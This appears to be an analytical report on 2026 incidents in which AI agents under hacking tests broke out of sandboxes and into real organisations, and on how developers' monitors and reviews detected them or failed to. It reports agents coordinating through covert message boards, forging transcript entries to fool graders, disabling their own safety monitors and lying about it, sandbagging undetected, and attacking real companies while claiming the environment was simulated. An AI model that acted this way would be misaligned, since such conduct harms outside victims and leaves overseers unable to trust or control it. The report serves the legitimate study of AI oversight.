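Neither company had enough information to settle the question alone. Hugging Face had the hostname but could not see the test, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with the attack. They had been in contact since 17 July, when OpenAI was asking about the attack as a possible victim. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by then, telling OpenAI could have saved up to three days.

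### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's trouble with Artifactory began two months before the intrusion. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

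Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and observed cases of forbidden internet access. The team had detected the problem and knew that an agent was responsible. The failure seems to have been in escalating the problem to someone with the authority to deal with it. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what communication between agents could lead to.

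On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory both to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory a day earlier, and the responders apparently missed this.

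The alert on 27 June came quickly, and the responders identified the agents responsible. But they did not recognise how far the agents had gone beyond their task, perhaps because probing for weaknesses is normal in a hacking test. Escalation also failed, and the leaders again did not learn of the message board.

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it out of service, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and software that let the agents run commands. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, revoked the credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes. The next day it reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

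By then OpenAI had detected a serious compromise and knew that its agents had caused it. It failed to recognise that they would look for another way round. The response fixed the flaw the agents had used, but on 8 July they built a new message board out of folder names and got back onto the internet through Artifactory.

The failure from 8 to 19 July was one of detection. OpenAI had a second model that could have helped by reviewing the agent's risky actions before they took effect, but had not used it in these tests. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company has since extended its monitoring of agents' chains of thought.

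OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Halting the run on 27 June would have stopped it two weeks before the intrusion, but the restart in July showed that a short pause might not have been enough. OpenAI would also have had to find out why its agents kept trying to get round the restrictions.

Who noticed first therefore depends on the event. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its servers, but an OpenAI team had noticed agents breaking the rules about 46 days before that attack began.

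### What outside investigators found in the transcripts

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

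OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed they recognised the attack as outside their task. It also suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and that stealing solutions, the motive early accounts emphasised, was less important.

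These numbers make the missed detection harder to excuse, because a monitor that caught only one in a hundred of the 700 participating agents would still have flagged about seven. But the investigators were searching with hindsight, and the transcripts were so long that they had to use AI agents for much of the reading, which they describe as often unreliable.

The transcripts were also imperfect. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to alter them. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample expressed clear interest in tampering. Some developed a method that made a transcript show one command when the agent had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such false entries, all on a small scale.

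OpenAI's account is more reassuring, as it found that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two reports describe different copies of the record. According to both reports, the agents were trying to deceive automatic graders, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. The agents also showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, where they discussed the tampering openly. A monitor that read this reasoning as well as the commands would have had plenty of warning, whereas one that read only the commands might have missed some false entries.

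The investigation cannot establish when OpenAI should have noticed. It focused on 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the incident. The data also left out a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, but the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

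They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that they wanted developers to remain willing to invite outsiders, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text.

### An unusual target

Hugging Face was better prepared for this attack than most organisations would have been. It already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and its staff could set up another large model during an emergency. They work with AI every day, so they were more likely to recognise an agent from its behaviour. A hotel or a small hospital might not have checked its logs, or might have seen the same unfamiliar logins and blamed a human intruder.

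The attack was also large and often clumsy. A single agent that copied one file and left would have given the alarm system far fewer signals to connect. Forlini reports that the agents had reached outside accounts on four services in all. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly, so some of them may have learned of the misuse only from OpenAI.

The conditions were unusual at OpenAI too. It had switched off the filters it applies to customers' use of its models, and a hacking test gives agents a reason to do things that would look suspicious anywhere else. The case is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a developer would notice a customer's agent misbehaving. It is more worrying as evidence about internal testing. OpenAI chose the tasks and held the transcripts, but still took nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover that its agents were behind it.

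Hugging Face's defences worked against the noisy July break-in, but agents had used its platform without permission before. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository and a small program for relaying web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The tokens were valid and the platform is meant to host repositories and programs, so the activity would have looked much like ordinary use to Hugging Face's systems.

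## What the developer sees while agents are running

OpenAI held transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet Hugging Face noticed the attack first. This is surprising, because the developer of a hosted model receives the agent's reasoning and requests while the agent works. The case for expecting the developer to notice first rests on four premises:

1. The developer can read the agent's reasoning and every tool call.
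2. It does read them while the agent is running.
3. Its monitors recognise misbehaviour.
4. Someone acts on the alarm.

The developer can step in only if all four premises hold together. If each one holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones do, the developer would catch about 66% of misbehaving agents in time (0.9⁴). Nobody knows the real rates, but each premise has failed at least once in 2026.

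### How live monitoring works

Agents produce far more text than a company's staff could read, so developers rely on automated monitors, many of which are AI models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company set up after the Hugging Face attack.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes many internal values for each one. The system's classifiers check these values at every token and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. The investigator examines the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Cases that still look worrying go to more capable investigators, which use more computing power.

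OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

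Suppose an agent enters another company's server at 02:00 during an overnight test, and the monitors raise a concern at 02:10. If everyone meets the 30-minute targets, staff receive the page by 02:40 and pause the test by 03:10. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed hours to gain administrator-level access, but too slow for the 13-minute burst of requests that hit Perplexity. The targets also don't cover how long the monitors take to raise a concern.

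OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Some monitors check an action before it takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that Anthropic built for its test environments after its agents broke into outside systems. The table compares this monitor with others at the two companies.

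| Monitor | When it checks | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | While the agent works | Staff get an alert or a page and can pause the run |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Before a tool call that needs extra permissions | It asks the user to confirm or blocks the call |
| OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents | Alongside the work, sometimes after the action | It may stop the conversation and can alert the customer |
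| Anthropic's classifier for test environments | Before the tool call runs | It blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code | Before any action that no rule explicitly allows | It denies the action, but the agent can try another; after three denials in a row, it asks the user |
| Anthropic's offline monitor | After the agent has acted | A second filter checks the flag |

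Blocking an action can prevent harm that an alert would only report. But a monitor that judges each action separately can miss a plan spread over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. In one case, the model got round a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable. Its aim of circumventing the scanner was explicit in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions, and then restored access for some users.

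In that case OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, and it noticed the problem without outside warning. Its tests before deployment had missed these failures, so it learned of them only by watching the model do real work.

### What the developer cannot read

The developer cannot monitor a downloadable model that someone runs on their own hardware, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. This will matter more as such models improve. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

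Developers who use hosted models may not be able to read all of a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language. Classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical values can still check this reasoning, but people and text-based monitors can't read it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Because Astra was following instructions, these results don't show how often it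 would evade monitoring of its own accord.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Part of that drop could come from Astra's more guarded reasoning, which gives a monitor less to flag. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also more likely to stay within its authorised scope, so the improvement is probably real, though the flag count may overstate it.

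A transcript also shows only what comes back to the model. If an agent changes a setting on a stranger's server and the server returns "OK", the developer can't see that the change shut down a hotel's booking system. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested a monitor on one of its own incidents, and suggested that an agent's harm may be hard to detect from a transcript alone.

Customers' choices further limit what the developer sees. OpenAI lets customers connect agents to its models through more than one interface. Its misalignment monitoring does not cover one of these, Chat Completions, although other safety checks do. On another interface, the monitoring system can send an alert, but it stops a conversation automatically only if the customer preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. OpenAI says elsewhere that it monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, which is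 hard to reconcile with the exception for Chat Completions unless customers can't run Astra with tools through that interface.

Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI stores none of their data. The system may still send them an alert, but the alert may give no reason. The customer then has to find out from its own logs what looked wrong. Privacy settings also restrict later reviews. In one project, OpenAI used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour, but included only users whose settings allowed the company to use their data to improve its models.

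### The runs that nobody was watching

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Before July 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on the two kinds of work it considered riskiest: its staff's use of coding agents, most of which it monitored, and the training of its most advanced models. It did not monitor all the other training and test runs in which agents had tools.

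Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring. It watched its internal coding agents and monitored some high-risk tests in real time. But for most tests, it ran automated reviews only after the agents had finished, and only on a sample of the transcripts. The company concluded that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked tests, especially those in environments built by outside firms.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose a developer reviews a random 5% of its transcripts, and six runs contain a break-in. The sample has about a 26% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95⁶). The developer would have to review about 39% of the transcripts to raise that chance to 95%.

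The tests were not closely monitored, partly because they were hacking exercises, which would constantly set off a monitor built to spot attacks. Anthropic leaves two of its production classifiers out of such tests for this reason. As a result, some of the agents most likely to attack something were among the least closely watched.

Both companies have since extended their monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all training and test runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. These rules are only a few months old and apply only to the companies that adopted them.

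Nobody knows how much misbehaviour took place in the runs that nobody reviewed. METR's list of 44 incidents doesn't show this, because it includes only cases that someone noticed and documented.

### Six bad runs in 141,006

A monitor that reads every run still has to pick out the few bad ones. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and identified three incidents, which involved six runs. If 6 of 141,006 runs were bad, a monitor that caught 99% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag about 147 runs, of which about 141 would be false alarms.

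- Genuine alarms: 6 × 0.99 ≈ 6
- False alarms: 141,000 × 0.001 = 141

Only 4% of the about 147 alarms are genuine, even though the monitor judges 99.9% of runs correctly. Catching every bad run would barely raise that share, because there are only six. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor would have to flag no more than about six of the 141,000 harmless runs, or roughly 0.004%.

If each alarm took 20 minutes to check, one person could get through 147 of them in 49 hours. But Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. At the same error rate, that search would have produced about 481,000 false alarms, which would take one person about 80 years of full-time work to check.

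Developers therefore review alarms in several stages, as OpenAI does. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews the 147 alarms, keeping 95% of the genuine ones and 5% of the false ones. Staff would then receive about six genuine alarms and seven false ones. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, and a passage in the transcript that misleads the first may well mislead the second.

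Long runs make false alarms more likely. Suppose the 0.1% error rate applied to each action instead of each run, and the errors were independent. An agent that took 2,000 harmless actions, roughly as many as in one of Anthropic's incidents, would have an 86% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. A developer could reduce these alarms by waiting for several flags in the same run, but might miss an agent that did one terrible thing.

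### Testing monitors on past incidents

Both companies have since checked whether their monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would have arrived by 10 July, at least nine days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation.

Such an early page could have prevented the breach, but only if staff had stopped the test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and let the test continue. OpenAI's claim doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so we don't know how many unnecessary pages the team would have received before this one.

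Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor on the three incidents it had found in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
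|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers for malicious hacking | Blocked; flagged over 40% of turns | Blocked; flagged over 40% of turns | Blocked; flagged over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Probably missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught, but only because the model described the harm |

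The offline monitor failed on the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also a Claude model, classified the attack as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Withholding the agent's reasoning from the monitor helped in that case, but it would have hurt in the case of the internal research model. The monitor caught that model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm it had done. The tool calls and results alone raised no flag. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. That would have caught both incidents, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

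Anthropic judged that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. Auto mode blocked few of the research model's actions, possibly because the run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise and Anthropic had told the monitor not to block intended exercises. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with auto mode on, the agent often tried to get around a block with similar actions, but the monitor blocked those too.

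Tests like these tend to make monitors look better than they are. Anthropic built its new blocking monitors in response to the July incidents, so it isn't surprising that the monitors catch those incidents. When OpenAI searched its old transcripts, it used what it had learned from the attack to make its monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. Anthropic did not build its auto mode and offline monitors specifically to catch sandbox escapes, and each did worse on at least one incident.

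A high catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms. Anthropic's hacking classifiers stopped all three runs, but they triggered while processing the instructions, which described an offensive hacking exercise. They would have stopped harmless exercises too.

Three incidents are also a very small sample. A monitor that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all three one time in eight. And the test includes only incidents that Anthropic found. If some agents misbehave without leaving an obvious sign in the transcript, those cases will be missing from the test for the same reason that a monitor would miss them.

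A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's builders had never seen, mixed with many ordinary runs. OpenAI's evasion tests on Astra, which gave a less reassuring result, come closer because the agent was trying to avoid detection.

### From the alarm to a decision

Staff who mostly see false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic had a similar problem with the practice tasks it uses to train models. Its automated monitors flagged some tasks as faulty, for example because a model could cheat on them, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

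OpenAI's new procedure similarly requires staff who receive the most serious kind of alert to have a reason for letting the activity continue. In June, the responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new procedure will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but because a missed break-in can't be undone, it accepts needless pauses that usually delay research by a few hours.

The procedure applies only if the system rates the alert as serious enough and the alert reaches someone. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened its monitoring. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, explains that both agents were doing routine engineering work and interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One agent switched off the alerts to staff, so the monitor kept recording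 problems but nobody heard about them. The other removed a monitor from a program it was updating.

The first case dates from 3 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second on 6 October. In that case, the user had asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, and the agent falsely said no. The question suggests the user already had doubts, so a person checking the agent's work may have noticed first. Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run.

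OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent started new work with monitoring turned off. OpenAI could still read what the first agent did, but not the new work. It has since told its auto-review system to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to automatically shut down any category of work that lacks an adequate case for how it will monitor that work.

These incidents undermine the assumption that what a developer can see of its own agents is fixed. Agents that write and maintain a company's software may also change the software that monitors them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour yet. Even if the agents were only following instructions too literally, they left staff with less information than staff thought they had.

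### Why developers spot misuse more easily

Developers have been better at noticing people who use agents to do harm, such as the 793 users whom Anthropic penalised. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group using Claude Code against about thirty organisations. It judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state, banned the accounts and told the affected organisations.

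Misuse often shows in the request itself. If someone asks an agent to steal a company's passwords, the developer has evidence before the agent does anything, which is why Anthropic's hacking classifiers could flag the instructions alone. But an agent can also misbehave after a harmless request, such as one for a dishwasher manual. The developer then has no evidence until the agent goes wrong, perhaps hours later and in a single step among thousands.

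The developer also knows its own rules, so it can judge misuse without asking the customer. But to recognise misbehaviour, it has to know what the customer wanted, and some of that may never appear in the transcript. An agent that deletes 10,000 files may be destroying a company's records or doing what its owner arranged with a colleague by phone. OpenAI therefore warns its customers that a flag does not prove an agent acted against instructions.

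People who misuse agents also tend to do it repeatedly. A criminal may open several accounts, repeat the same requests or attack a series of companies, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to spot the pattern. But an agent may misbehave only once, while working for a customer with a long and clean history, and a search for suspicious accounts would probably miss that customer.

Even for misuse, the first party to publish an incident was not necessarily the first to notice it. A developer can announce with little embarrassment that it has caught a hacker, while a target that spotted the same intrusion earlier may prefer to keep quiet. Targets may therefore have already found some of the cases that developers reported first.

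## What developers find when they search old records

A developer that misses an agent's misbehaviour at the time can still find it later if it has kept the transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its old records and found three break-ins that its Claude models had committed during hacking tests. It found a fourth in August. The first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Unlike OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic knew before its targets did, but it learned of the break-ins months after they happened and started looking only because OpenAI had gone public.

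### Three incidents in one day

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It stopped all the tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 runs, and by 24 July Anthropic had identified three incidents across six of them. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and its contractor, Irregular, on 27 July.

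The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open, and the instructions did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gives a fuller account and adds the fourth incident.

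| Model | Runs | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system, collected credentials and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text | August |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and got into its user database | The company's server stopped responding (in the run Anthropic studied most closely) | July |
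| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious Python package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped | July |

In three of the four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its proper target. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The Opus 4.6 model had cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a second set-up error stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. An alert on the first failed attempt would have prompted someone to check the run before the break-in, without anyone having to judge whether the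 hacking was permitted.

### The fourth incident and the wider search

Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. The company had relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The incident was in that set, so even a perfect reading of the selected transcripts would have missed it. Staff came across the omitted transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. By then the break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

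Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These came from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, from many tests unrelated to hacking, from training, and from subagents, which are helpers that another agent starts. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. A Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

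If no public address appeared in the transcript, the first stage would miss an agent that did all its damage inside the company's own network, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. It could also miss an agent that reached the internet through a script that assembled the address without showing it in the transcript. It could not find anything in transcripts that Anthropic had deleted or left out of the 481 million.

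In the second stage, one Claude model judged the work of others. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had already persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors to pass its attack, and a reviewer from the same family of models could make the same mistake. Some harm also can't be seen in a transcript.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic designed it knowing what those incidents looked like. Reading a sample of the rejected transcripts by hand could not rule out many missed cases either. If staff read a random 1,000 of the transcripts that the second stage had cleared and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the cleared transcripts were bad, which would still allow more than 27,000 missed cases. A better check would be to hide altered copies of real incidents among the 481 million transcripts and count how many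 the search caught.

The result also does not rule out less serious cases. In an earlier check of its recent internal tests, Anthropic had found models exploiting various flaws in their sandboxes, though none had compromised an outside system.

### What the targets missed

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the three. Anthropic also did not say which two had replied, so outsiders could not tell whether the security company was one of them.

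Opus 4.7 broke into the company's systems in four separate runs, leaving plenty for the company to notice. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent copied the email addresses of all the application's users, read private chats and deleted an account. It also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind (CTF usually stands for "capture the flag"). An administrator who saw such a name in the list of users might have wondered about it, but would more likely have suspected a human hacker than an AI company's test.

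The agents mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no password. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the real domain matching its fictional company lacked several common security practices. A company with such gaps is probably also less likely to have someone reading its logs, which makes the targets in these incidents nearly the opposite of Hugging Face. An agent that tries many systems and enters the easiest will therefore tend to end up in systems that nobody is monitoring.

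The case also makes the developer look slightly better at noticing misbehaviour than it is, because a search of old records mainly turns up intrusions that the targets missed or could not trace. If one of these organisations had noticed an agent and traced it to Anthropic, the company would have heard about the intrusion at the time instead of discovering it later.

### A package removed within the hour

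Mythos 5's attack began with a document in the exercise with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a certain Python package. No such package existed. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI and wait for the company's machines to install it.

The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it looked for a phone number so that it could get one. It tried to find money to pay for the number but failed. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it went online.

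PyPI reacted far faster than any other party in the four incidents, but it apparently did not recognise that an AI agent was responsible. Software removed the package, and Anthropic later had to tell the PyPI team what had happened and supply identifying details. A criminal could have uploaded a package that looked the same, using a throwaway account and code that stole credentials. PyPI could protect its users from the package without knowing who had uploaded it.

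Anthropic now believes that all 15 outside systems that had already run the code belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. Some of these companies may well have judged the package malicious. But the agent used credentials it had taken from one company's scanner to get into that company's live database.

The removal did not stop the agent either. It was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Someone could have ended the run only if they knew that an agent was at work and who was running it.

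A person reading the transcript during the run would have had ample warning. Early on, the model's reasoning described publishing the package on the real internet as "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then convinced itself that the internet it could see was simulated. It decided to use a malicious package about 1,300 actions before the first upload, in a run of roughly 1,900 actions. Even if the run took only ten hours, that would have given about seven hours' warning at an even pace.

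### The contractor that ran the tests

Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the environment and did not notice the break-ins. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that the firm also ran the test environments involved in a similar disclosure by Meta. OpenAI says a set-up error in Irregular's tests let its models reach the public internet too. Agents from three developers had therefore misbehaved in tests run by the same contractor.

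Irregular published its own findings on 14 August, after its customers had published theirs. It had designed one exercise to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers usually check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses, but in a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain.

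Irregular gives two reasons why the problem was hard to see. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. And, as at Anthropic, the permitted attacks in a hacking test set off most monitoring tools. Irregular also typically runs thousands of simulations or more and delivers results within 48 to 72 hours.

These are good reasons why an alarm for attacks would not have worked, but they are less convincing as an explanation for missing the open connection. If a test should be offline, any traffic to a public address other than the model's own servers is a fault, whatever the agent is doing there. A program could detect such traffic without having to recognize hacking. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could also have checked for open connections beforehand.

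Irregular, the contractor, may not have understood which tests should be offline. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, and it now promises to document each exercise's set-up more clearly with its customers. Irregular could have seen the internet traffic in the logs, but someone who thinks a test may use the internet has no reason to worry about such traffic. Anthropic knew what it meant to allow but did not see the traffic.

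Irregular held logs from several developers' tests, so it could have used one customer's discovery to look for the same fault in the others' runs. After working with a customer on the problem, it disabled the affected test and reviewed the relevant logs. It traced the public disclosures to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's three July incidents, since each came from a different exercise. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the firm gave few details about how it had fixed the faults.

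### From a set-up error to misalignment

In July, Anthropic initially concluded that the incidents were mainly an operational failure, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable, given the models' instructions. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

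By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems alongside the security failure. On 9 September, after several experiments had changed its view, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

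Anthropic also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model mentioned that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet made it abandon its planned route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

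The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of good behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 said openly that its target was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it, the model always admitted that it had none.

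These experiments are limited because a replay starts from a transcript that may already contain many harmful actions, which may make the model more likely to continue, and because Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the answers. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading. The experiments show only that the model's stated belief did not reliably predict what it would do.

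Anthropic could detect the break-ins without settling what its models believed, because the transcripts showed them accessing systems they had no authorisation to enter. The models' stated reasons mattered more for deciding what kind of problem it had found. If a model attacks a company only because somebody left a connection open, closing the connection should be enough. But if the model tends to explain away evidence that gets in the way of its task, it might do the same in other kinds of work, so the developer has to check those too. A reviewer who reads the agent's reasons first may be talked out of a correct suspicion, so it is safer to compare the agent's actions with its permissions before reading its explanation.

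### What a search of old records needs

Anthropic found a January incident in August only because it still had the transcript. If it had kept its test records for 30 days, its default for customers' data in 2025, the review that began on 23 July would have reached back only to late June and missed the incidents from January and April. Searching old records is therefore likely to work better on a developer's own tests than on its customers' agents, whose records it may have promised to delete.

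Anthropic also knew what to look for. Any contact with the internet is suspicious in a test that should be offline, so a simple filter could discard 98% of the transcripts. The same filter would be nearly useless for customers' agents that routinely browse the web. To find misbehaviour among those agents, the developer would have to know which sites and systems each customer meant its agent to use.

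Lastly, a developer has to decide to search. Anthropic needed one day to find the first three incidents, so almost all of the delay came before the search began. If it had run the same search every week, it could have found each of the three within about eight days, slightly faster than the nine-day median for victims who detected their own intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases. But until July, Anthropic believed that these tests had no internet access and saw no need to check for break-ins. OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to check, and OpenAI had connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. The alarm at Hugging Face thus led, through OpenAI and then Anthropic, to the discovery of break-ins at other organisations, which had never raised an alarm themselves.

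## What the organisation or person running the agent sees

The deployer set the agent's task, granted its permissions and has some idea of what the result should look like, so it can usually tell an unauthorised act from one that is odd but permitted. A developer often has to guess what its customer meant the agent to do.

The deployer can also more easily recognise that an agent is responsible. Hugging Face had to work out from its logs that its intruder was an agent, but someone whose database disappears while an agent is working on it has an obvious reason to suspect the agent.

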